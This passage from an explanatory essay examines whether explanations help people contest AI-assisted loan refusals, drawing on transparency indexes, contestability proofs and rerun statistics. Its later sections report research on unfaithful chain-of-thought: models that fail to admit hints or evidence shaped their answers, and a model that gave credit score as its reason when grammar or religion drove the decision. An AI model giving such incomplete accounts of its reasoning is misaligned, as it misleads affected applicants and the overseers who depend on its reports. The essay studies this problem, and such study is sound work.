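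| Patients | People to protect | Correctness, fairness |
| Authorities | Regulator | Compliance |

Only the list for clinicians includes interpretability. The list for patients has correct and fair decisions, which they surely want, but the research team held its design workshop with clinicians and machine learning researchers and then interviewed clinicians. A patient might also have asked for a reason, or for a chance to say that the record of her infection was out of date. Intensive-care patients are hard to interview, but refused loan applicants are much easier to find, so a lender would have less excuse for leaving them out.

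Article 86 of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation, and they can complain to a market surveillance authority, so the claim that the Act leaves them without a role goes slightly too far. But the right begins only after a decision, and a complaint needs grounds for thinking that someone has infringed the Act. No provision gives a patient or an applicant a role while the provider chooses an explanation method and checks its own system, and the provider has a strong incentive to choose a method that suits its engineers and its customer.

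Hummel and colleagues think explanation researchers could fill the gap by designing for the conversation between clinician and patient, then passing what the two need up to the hospital and the developer. In lending, the equivalent would be an explanation the loan officer could go through with the applicant. This approach depends on a conversation, but the lender in the loan example sends a letter.

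### What model cards were for

Early work on documentation aimed at a wider audience. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Each card would describe a model's purpose and tests and report how well the model performed for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types. The researchers expected developers, companies and policymakers to read the cards, as well as the people a model affects, who might use a card to understand the model and seek a remedy.

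Their worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a tool that scored comments for toxicity. Each had a fairly definite job, so a developer could measure its errors group by group. The developer of a frontier model does not know whether customers will use it to assess loans, write poems or check contracts, and cannot publish an error rate for all of them. The vendor of a lending product would have to test that product and write the card itself. An applicant who found such a card could compare error rates for people like her to help her decide whether to suspect the product.

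Developers often leave out the parts she would need most, the limitations and test results that help someone decide whether to rely on a model or challenge it. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers most consistently filled in the section on training, which helps other engineers reuse a model, and were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Many of the cards describe small or experimental models that nobody uses to make decisions about people, so the audit is better evidence of developers' habits than of harm to applicants.

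### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a more demanding check on the largest developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then reply, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points on average.

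Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Wan and colleagues read the fall as a loss of transparency, but they had also replaced 55 of the 100 questions, left only 9 unchanged and made several stricter, so nobody can tell from the averages how much of the fall was real. Some of it was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of those contacted agreed to prepare reports, down from 74%.

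The weakest categories cover data, computing power and what happens after release. Full marks in most of them would still do little for the applicant:

| Category | Average score | What full disclosure could tell a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Almost nothing about her own case |
| Usage data | 25% | Whether lending is a common use of the model |
| Computing power | 26% | Nothing |
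| Impact | 29% | The model's main outside products, which might include the one that assessed her |
| Risks | 32% | Which risks the developer examined, perhaps including discrimination |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Whether the developer allows lending decisions, and on what conditions |

The last row is the most useful to her. All 13 companies state which uses they permit and prohibit. If a developer's policy required a person to review every loan decision and the lender skipped this, she would have something specific to complain about. But she would first need to know which model the product used, and no law described so far clearly entitles her to find out.

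None of the 100 questions covers whether an applicant rejected by a product built on the model can get an explanation or have a mistake corrected. The omission is reasonable because the index rates model developers, who do not make these decisions. But a company could score 100 even if rejected applicants could do neither.

The regulator would learn more from the index, though with gaps. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the release. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a regulator could not rule out that a model had seen the answers. Wan and colleagues also found that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential facts about the model, such as its size. European authorities can demand some of this information privately,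 so they may know more than a company's public score suggests.

Paying customers benefit most clearly. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore wants assurances before it buys. In the loan example, the vendor can ask a developer hard questions and buy elsewhere if the answers are poor, but the applicant has no contract with the developer and did not choose the model.

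Even well-informed readers have trouble finding what companies publish. To check their work on the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude 4 search the same kinds of public sources. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 questions, and missed information that they had found on 4 to 16. It did best with facts about use and effects, which tend to be scattered over many pages. An applicant with a capable AI assistant could now search those pages herself, provided the company has published the information.

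### Whether any of it reaches the applicant

When work done for developers leads them to correct a model, it also benefits people other than developers and their customers. If testing leads a developer to stop a lending model from penalising clumsy grammar, an applicant who would have been refused for hers gets the loan, whether or not she ever hears of the testing. Drug trials likewise help patients even though only scientists read the full results.

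Methods built for developers can also reach other people. Attribution scores have mostly served technical staff, but the hospital team found a way to show them to clinicians. Amodei says Anthropic will try to sell interpretability to industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. He gives the example of mortgage lending, where he says the law requires explanations that opaque models cannot provide. That may be too strong, because American lenders must state specific reasons for a refusal but do not have to explain a model's inner workings, and by March 2026 Better was offering lenders its underwriting engine inside ChatGPT. But he is probably right that legal duties create demand, since a lender that must give accurate reasons has more cause to pay for tools that find them than a lender with no such duty. The rights of affected people can therefore influence research that companies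 do for their own purposes.

Developers' knowledge of faults spreads less easily. Suppose a developer discovers before release that its model marks down poor grammar, and reduces the effect without removing it. The vendor needs to know this so that it can test for the remaining effect on loan files, and the regulator needs to know too. But the minimum information that the AI Act guarantees to companies building on a model does not include differences between groups, and safety reports concentrate on catastrophic risks. Amodei's proposed disclosure rule would help only if it covered what the company found as well as the methods it used.

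Developers also decide which faults are worth looking for. A small research team that can study only one of deception and the treatment of loan applicants may reasonably choose deception, since a deceptive model could do far more damage. If every laboratory made the same choice, ordinary unfairness in lending and hiring would be left to vendors, who know less about the model, and to regulators, who usually get involved later.

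Some mistakes cannot be caught by any test before release. When the developer examined the model, the applicant had not yet applied for her loan, and the stranger's missed payments may not yet have been in her credit report. Someone still has to show her the entry before she can dispute it.

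## Do explanations help people overturn wrong decisions?

If explanations help people overturn wrong decisions, there is a good case for writing them for the affected person first, but if they rarely help, the effort might be better spent on regulators. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out to prove that three well-known kinds of explanation are not enough on their own.

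Freiesleben and colleagues start by distinguishing recourse from contestation. A loan applicant seeking recourse accepts that the lender was right to expect her not to repay, while one who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid. Researchers have built many tools for recourse but few for contestation, and Freiesleben and colleagues think this is mainly because nobody had defined precisely what a challenge needs to show.

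### What counts as a wrong refusal

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who they are. So it sets a threshold, t, and approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above it. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions:

- **the ideal decision:** approve if she will in fact repay
- **the warranted decision:** approve if p(x) > t, where x is her true data and p(x) is the chance that someone with those data repays
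- **the actual decision:** approve if p̂(x̃) > t, where x̃ is the data in the lender's file and p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate

A lender that requires an 80% chance of repayment will refuse people with a 70% chance, although most of them would repay. Those who would have repaid can truthfully say that the lender misjudged them, but it assessed their data correctly and accepted such mistakes when it chose the threshold. If a refusal differs from the warranted decision, however, the lender has broken its own rule.

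There are also two weaker findings, about people whose data are very similar to hers. The model may decide wrongly about one of them, or it may merely misestimate someone's chances. Neither is a reason to reverse her refusal, since most models make mistakes somewhere.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge the lender only by its own standards. They argue that most disputes never reach a court, and that a lender that stands by its principles should correct a decision that violates them. The paper leaves aside complaints about the standards themselves, such as that the 80% threshold is too strict or that lenders should not consider an applicant's neighbourhood at all.

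### Why a strange explanation proves so little

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that people can challenge decisions by comparing the explanations with their own intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example that seems to support this. They trained a model on German credit records and looked for the refusal closest to an approval. The applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the model would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make a loan safer, so something is clearly wrong.

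The model was a deliberately crude decision tree with no limit on its growth. It was right about 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Even with a model this bad, the applicant cannot prove that her own refusal was a mistake.

Suppose she is right that two such similar applications deserve the same answer. The model gave them different answers, so one of them is wrong, but she can't learn from the counterfactual whether the model wrongly refused her application or wrongly approved the other.

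The paper proves with an invented example that the second possibility can occur. Each applicant has a value x between 0 and 1, which is also their chance of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x above, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 is refused, and the counterfactual tells her that a value just above 0.25 would have led to approval. She would be right to expect the same answer as someone so similar, but both have a chance of repaying well below 0.5, so both should be refused. If she complained, the lender should respond by no longer approving applicants just above 0.25.

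LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one applicant, can reveal even less. In the same example, LIME would show for an applicant at 0.6 that a higher value lowers her score, when it should raise it. This shows that the model's estimates are wrong. At 0.55, the model puts the chance of repayment at 0.9 rather than 0.55. But both numbers are above the threshold, and the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of her. The inference that the estimates are wrong also requires LIME's weighted sum to fit the model closely, with an average squared error smaller than the variance of the suspicious input's term in the sum.

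Anchors, the third method, looks for a short rule where nearly all similar people who meet it get the same answer from the model. For the German records, one such rule combined certain checking-account categories with a loan of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who met it. A loan officer might believe that people with long loans and a certain level of savings deserve approval. Ten training applicants met both rules. If the officer is right, the model makes mistakes on applicants like these, but a refused applicant without those savings learns nothing about her own case.

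An applicant who does have the savings is better off than this suggests. If the officer's rule is correct and she meets it, she was wrongly refused. But she could have argued that from the rule and her bank balance, without an explanation of the model. The hard part is proving that the rule is correct, which means showing that borrowers who meet it repay.

All this assumes that the intuitions are correct, but often they aren't. A lender can reasonably approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign. The proofs cover three methods and three kinds of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same limit to apply to others, including methods that study a model's internal workings, but they have not proved it.

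### Evidence that can reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: wrong data, overlooked facts and disagreement among equally good models.

To challenge a refusal based on wrong data, an applicant has to prove what the entry should have been and show that the model would approve the corrected file. If it would, and the model is sound, the refusal was a mistake. The lender can hardly deny that the model is sound while using it to refuse people. In the loan example, the lender would delete the stranger's missed payments and run the file again. The applicant therefore needs to see her data and be able to test the model on a corrected version.

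Overlooked facts are true, relevant facts that the model did not use. A student whom a school accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. The loan applicant might show that she missed payments because she was in hospital. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such facts with a theorem that ideal models make no more mistakes, on average, when they use more evidence. The theorem holds if the threshold is 50%, where a bad loan and a wrongful refusal count equally. But a lender with an 80% threshold in effect treats a bad loan as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. For that lender, more evidence lowers the expected cost of mistakes but can increase their number, because the lender may refuse more people who would have repaid.

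Overlooked facts are also hard to use to challenge a decision. The lender probably has no model that includes hospital stays, so the applicant has to persuade a person that hers changes her odds of repaying. Other applicants have no evidence that could help them at the time. For example, every available fact may suggest that someone will default, but he later wins the lottery and repays.

Disagreement among models arises because a lender could have built its model in many equally defensible ways. Data scientists choose settings partly by convention, and some choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, are arbitrary. Models built from the same data by the same process can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about one applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 38 approve her and 62 refuse her. Only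 one answer is correct for her data:

- If it is approval, the 62 models that refuse her are wrong.
- If it is refusal, the 38 models that approve her are wrong.

Either way, at least 38 of the 100 are wrong about her. The general formula for the estimated bound is

min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(0.38, 0.62) = 0.38

So if the lender picked at random from all the models it could have built this way, the chance that the model would be wrong about her is at least about 38%. Because this estimate comes from only 100 models, it could easily be 5 percentage points too high or too low.

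This number shows that the result depended heavily on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to look at the file again. It is not the probability that her refusal was wrong. The lender has already picked its model, and that model's answer is either right or wrong. Another refused applicant, whom 62 models would approve and 38 refuse, also gets 0.38, although that refusal looks much more doubtful.

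Models can agree on a wrong decision. If all 100 models refuse an applicant, the bound is zero, but they may share a flaw in their training data. The theorem also assumes that the applicant's file is accurate. If the file mistakenly lists a stranger's missed payments, all 100 models could refuse her because of them.

These three kinds of evidence support different answers about whom interpretability should serve. An applicant cannot train 100 models to measure their disagreement, so the lender or a regulator would have to do it for her. But the other two kinds depend on facts that perhaps only she knows.

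Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. Its right to express one's view could cover new facts, and Recital 71 mentions correcting inaccurate data and reducing errors. Their reading is strongest for a person's own data. It is weak for disagreement among models, because the GDPR never mentions such disagreement and recitals are not binding. They accept that training extra models and answering every submission could be expensive, but reply that a lender unable to support challenges perhaps should not automate the decision.

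### Choosing the right counterfactual

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and they ask only for the latter from a complaint. The refusal that became an approval when the applicant asked for 38 more might well warrant a review. But lenders could not sensibly review every refusal where the model makes an error on a similar application, because that could be most refusals.

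Counterfactual explanations can help most in discrimination cases. If a company would have interviewed a candidate had he been white, with everything else unchanged, that alone may be grounds for revoking the rejection. He does not have to show that he would have been good at the job. The proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues do not cover discrimination complaints, so they do not show that explanations are useless in these cases.

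A counterfactual explanation may be true but not help someone contest a decision. Huang and Grote describe a rejected candidate, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change will probably tell him about the experience, and he will go and get more instead of contesting the rejection. One counterfactual will rarely both show people what they can change and reveal discrimination, because discrimination usually concerns things they can't change. Employers also have an interest in picking the counterfactual that is harmless to them, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking.

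Listing every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A model might reject a black woman, and would still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were both. To rule out discrimination, someone has to check the combinations. With n protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are

2ⁿ − 1

of them, which is 3 for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

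Spotting other mistakes takes knowledge that most people lack. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The model has probably learned that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual helps him spot the mistake only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

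Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model several questions of their own. The loan applicant could ask what it would recommend if she had not missed payments, if the grammar in her covering letter were corrected, or if she had a different postcode. If the product runs on a language model, she might have to repeat each question, because the answers can vary. The lender would need to limit the number of questions, since someone who asked enough of them could copy the model or infer private information. Because many people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also propose case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, as Vredenburgh had suggested.

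This would help applicants much more than a single counterfactual chosen by the lender, but it would also cost much more. Huang and Grote acknowledge that people could use what they learn to game the system, and that already privileged people would be best placed to do so. They also assume for simplicity that the machine makes the whole decision. If a loan officer is involved, the applicant would also need to find out what the officer did with the machine's recommendation.

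An easier improvement is for the company to state what its explanation does and doesn't imply. Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards for this. Their sample card, based on a model trained on German credit records, tells an applicant without savings to open an account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It says that saving more won't spoil the result, but that opening a checking account, starting a new job or having another dependant might. The card is mainly a tool for recourse, but it also mentions that the explanation holds for similar applicants under 26.5, which might prompt someone to ask why the model uses age.

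### Górski's "regulatory fiction"

Łukasz Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, thinks better technical explanations would still not solve the problem. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, he calls them a "regulatory fiction", because a company can use them to formally comply with the law without telling the customer anything useful. He describes a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the weight its system gave each factor across all cases. A borrower might learn from such a disclosure that income generally counts for half of the score, even though her credit history decided her own case.

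Górski thinks lenders should justify their decisions instead. He draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how the result follows, but does not have to describe which neurons fired or how their attention wandered during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert cannot simply report what the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to simply report the score.

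A loan applicant could do more with a justification than with a list of the weights given to each factor. If the lender writes that the missed payments on her credit report make default more likely and that its policy is to refuse in such cases, she can dispute the record, the prediction or the policy. The Court of Justice of the European Union has suggested giving people counterfactual information, which describes how different data would have changed the decision. That would help her find the entry that led to the refusal, but it would not help her judge the policy.

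But a lender's justification can have little to do with how the decision was made. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the model's stated reason for refusing a loan was the credit score, when bad grammar had caused the refusal. A lender could write an excellent defence of refusing people with that score, and the applicant would never learn that someone with the same score and better grammar got the loan. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications, constrained by logical rules, which would make it easier to produce convincing letters, true or not. A justification is safest as an addition to a faithful account of the decision, and Górski does say that the right should include both.

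### Fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. The table gives average answers on seven-point scales, from ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026:

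| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. But a litigant who trusts a wrong ruling and does not appeal is worse off. The participants only imagined losing, and the reported results do not separate rulings that deserved an appeal from those that didn't. The study therefore cannot show whether explanations led people to better choices.

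Reassurance seems to have played a large part, since explaining how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for explaining the recommendation. A litigant cannot learn from a general description of a system whether the court got her own facts right. She could still reasonably expect fewer errors if the description gave her good grounds to think the system was reliable. However, in the study a feeling of respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a litigant can feel respected by a court that has decided her case wrongly.

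Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, warns that explanations produced after a decision can create misplaced trust, which is close to what Metikoš calls a procedural sedative. One would expect the Dublin results if both were right, but also if explanations helped people see that they had lost fairly.

Evidence on understanding is not encouraging either. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested explanations in a loan task. Participants who received counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who received it without any explanation (p = 0.039). They also understood their explanations less well than participants who saw which features mattered (p = 0.015). This counts against the common view that counterfactuals are the easiest kind of explanation for laypeople,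 although six participants called them helpful and easy to read. Eight participants found the feature-based explanations helpful, but 12 found them hard to understand and complained that they lacked reasoning.

Even the legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* found its credit explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Nine experts completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews. That is a tiny sample, but a refused applicant is unlikely to do better with the same explanations.

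To tell understanding from misplaced acceptance, an experiment has to include decisions that the researchers know to be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people receive refusals, 100 of them wrongly. These invented results show why the total number of appeals is not enough:

| | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
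| An explanation that informs | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| An explanation that reassures | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth. The first helps 30 more wronged people come forward, while the second loses 10.

Researchers could run this in a laboratory by giving each participant a financial history and a small real payment that depends on the result, then planting errors in some of the files. One group should receive a fluent but false explanation. If false explanations discouraged appeals as much as true ones, the effect could hardly be due to understanding. Participants in another group should see their full files and be able to test changes, as Huang and Grote propose. The researchers would then count how many wrong refusals each group overturned, which neither the Dublin study nor the loan task measured.

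A study of real lenders would be harder, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. But auditors could check a random sample of refused applicants' records for factual errors, then see who appealed and who won.

### What explanations can still do

Defenders of explanations have a good reply to the proofs by Freiesleben and colleagues, which assume that someone combines an explanation with general intuitions about lending. The loan applicant can combine her explanation with something she knows about herself, that she has never missed a payment.

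Huang and Grote argue that whether an explanation helps someone overturn a wrong decision depends on luck. They imagine Aisha, whose bank turns her down for a mortgage because it has miscalculated her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake if she got a counterfactual explanation about that ratio, but not if she got one about her savings, and nothing guarantees she gets the right one. They think the bank should ask customers to confirm their records, which would catch the error whatever the explanation mentioned.

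They are right that checking the full credit file is more reliable, but an explanation is probably more likely to reveal an error than they imply. An error that caused a refusal affected the result, so a faithful explanation is more likely to mention it than a random entry. A short list of reasons can still omit it, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. A long credit file is also tedious to check, and a letter listing the decisive entries shows the applicant where to start. Sending both would cost the lender little, since it already has the file.

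The other reply is that people deserve reasons even when the reasons change nothing. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) value people's ability to contest decisions because it respects their dignity as well as because it corrects errors. The importance of respect in the Dublin results suggests that many people feel the same way. But a lender that wants to show respect can go beyond a considerate letter by enclosing the applicant's file, telling her how to correct it, and promising that a person will read her reply.

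## What each reader would need from a frontier model

To contest a loan refusal, someone acting for the applicant needs, in addition to the refusal letter, a record complete enough to reproduce the decision, a way to rerun her file with a correction, and a way to tell whether the model's stated reasons are true. Lenders could provide the record and the reruns now. But stated reasons are still unreliable, and researchers cannot trace everything a frontier model does when it reads a loan file.

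### A record that someone could rerun

Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but little of what happens in between. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), an analysis with Ana Jankov for the privacy association IAPP, names six items that these logs often omit. In the loan example, the companies would probably hold them as follows, though contracts may divide them differently:

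| Item | In the usual log? | Likely holder | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Yes | Lender, vendor | Whether the file contained the stranger's missed payments |
| Model version | Often not | Vendor, developer | Whether a rerun tests the same model |
| Prompt | Often not | Vendor | Whether the instructions told the model to refuse anyone with missed payments |
| Retrieved documents | Often not | Lender, vendor | Which copy of the credit report the model read |
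| Settings | Often not | Vendor, or developer for defaults | How much the answers vary |
| Thresholds | Often not | Lender, vendor | How close she came to approval |
| Later processing | Often not | Vendor | Whether other software changed the recommendation |

The record should also show what the loan officer saw, whether he opened the credit report, and how often he rejects the product's recommendations. A court deciding whether the refusal was really automated would want to know the same things.

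According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a business that deploys someone else's model can typically access the logs, prompts, retrieved documents and configuration, but it cannot access the training data or the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. An outside investigator usually starts with only inputs and outputs, and depends on the model's owner for anything more. In the loan example, even the lender may have to ask the vendor for the prompt.

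Keeping a better log is ordinary software work, even with a frontier model. Rerunning the file is harder, because developers update and replace the models they host. A lender that has recorded the version can reproduce the decision only while the developer keeps that version available. Piernot warns that without version records and change logs, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed result.

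### Running the file again

A language model's answers vary because it usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary, but developers do not always let customers change it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used the provider's defaults for Claude Opus 5 because that model does not accept temperature and similar settings. A tester who cannot turn off the randomness has to measure it by running the same file many times.

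Suppose the lender runs the applicant's original file 100 times and the product recommends approval 22 times. The lender then replaces the stranger's missed payments with her own clean record, changes nothing else, and gets 81 approvals in another 100 runs. The difference is 59 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.22 × 0.78 / 100 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 100) ≈ 0.057

The 95% interval runs from 48 to 70 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, either way. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large. If the lender had run each version only ten times and seen the same rates, the interval would have extended about 35 points either way.

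The counts also put a lower bound on the chance that her own refusal depended on the entry. The original file led to refusal in 78 runs out of 100, and the corrected file in only 19. At most 19 of the 78 refusals would have happened without the entry, so at least 59 depended on it. If the lender has reproduced the original set-up, and the true rates are close to the measured ones, the chance that the product would have recommended approving her without the entry is at least 59/78, or about 76%.

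The test does not prove that the entry is wrong. She has to establish that from the credit agency's records. The test also does not show that she would repay the loan, or that the loan officer would have followed a recommendation to approve. If the missed payments were really hers, the same 59 points would mean only that the product gives missed payments a lot of weight, which the lender may well have intended.

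The 22 approvals are also awkward for the lender, because it relied on a single run and about one run in five would have recommended approving the same file. If it had used the majority recommendation from 11 runs, the product would have recommended approving the original file about 2% of the time and the corrected file about 99% of the time. Its decisions would have been more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

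A lender could still rig such a test by trying several corrections and reporting only the one whose result it liked. It should fix the edits and the number of runs in advance, and include an edit that ought to make no difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested models on credit files, résumés and emergency patients, included comparisons that changed only an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. If changing the applicant's hobby moved approvals from 22 to 40, the tester would have to ask what else was affecting the product's decisions before drawing conclusions about the missed payments.

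Rerunning one applicant's file reveals only large effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. If an applicant's chance of approval were near 50%, a tester would need about 1,400 runs of each version to distinguish an effect that small from luck. The researchers found it by comparing two versions of each of 2,500 applications.

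### The model's own reasons

Many frontier models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text, as it does the answer, and the text can leave out what influenced the result. A lender could store an incomplete chain of thought and show it to an applicant, and it would still read like the explanation she wants.

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning admits that the hint played a part. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts Anthropic's 2025 test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

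Those models are now old. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The spread is encouraging because it suggests that developers can do something about the problem, and training method predicted the rate better than size did. But the rate also depends on how the cases are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

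For a lender, Young's most useful result is that a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. A vendor that stores only the answers would lose most of these acknowledgments. Some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which makes the full text harder to keep.

A loan file differs from a hint in a question because the product has to draw its own conclusions from the applicant's documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested something closer to this. They asked 15 open-weight models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of which side the user favoured. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a software tool that the model appeared to have called.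 It was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

Every model admitted tailoring its answer less often when the evidence came through the tool, and less often when the evidence was raw. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 points for one model to 77 for another. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model followed the evidence without recording that it had decided to:

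silent use = share of answers that follow the evidence × (1 − share of those that admit it)

If half the answers follow the evidence and 40% of those admit it, the rate of silent use, meaning answers that follow the evidence without admitting it, is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent use between evidence in the user's message and evidence from a tool for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent use rose when the evidence was in the user's message.

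These were questions of opinion rather than loan decisions, so the percentages may not apply to lending. The result was worse in the religion test, which did involve loan decisions. When the sentence about religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. It could describe the same debts as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

Anthropic is more positive about its newer models. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the model's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". That is useful to someone monitoring an AI agent, who wants to know what it will do next, but less useful to the applicant. The reasoning can correctly predict that the model will refuse her without mentioning that her grammar influenced the decision.

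A factor mentioned in the model's written reasoning is therefore more useful to the applicant than one left out. If the reasoning describes her covering letter as careless, she can test whether that mattered by correcting the letter and running the file again. She learns little about whether the letter mattered if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Tracing what happened inside

Another way to find the real reasons is to look inside the model. Researchers call a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept a feature, and a set of connected parts that together carry out a task a circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced both in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method has four steps:

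1. They train a replacement model that imitates much of the original's internal activity, using 30 million features that people can often interpret.
2. For one prompt, they compute a graph of which features influenced which others, and remove the parts that made little difference to the answer.
3. They group features with related meanings by hand.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

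When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of the model's features showed Dallas features leading to Texas features, which helped produce the answer, Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer Sacramento. To explain a loan refusal, researchers would look for features that represent missed payments and clumsy grammar, suppress each group, and see which change turned the refusal into an approval.

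The fourth step matters most, since a graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from this method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that methods for explaining models' internal workings have lagged behind what the models can do, and warns that safety guarantees may fail if they rest on a partial understanding. A graph of the loan decision could likewise show the effect of the missed payments but leave out that of the grammar.

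The time required is another obstacle. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that one graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on an H100, a specialised AI chip. At that rate, tracing all 200 runs in the loan example would take about 67 hours of chip time, and a loan file is much longer than a simple question. Interpreting the results takes time too. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

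Automation is reducing the human work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping in the third step, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits traced through a model's own neurons can be about as compact as those traced through separately trained features, so researchers might not need to train those features.

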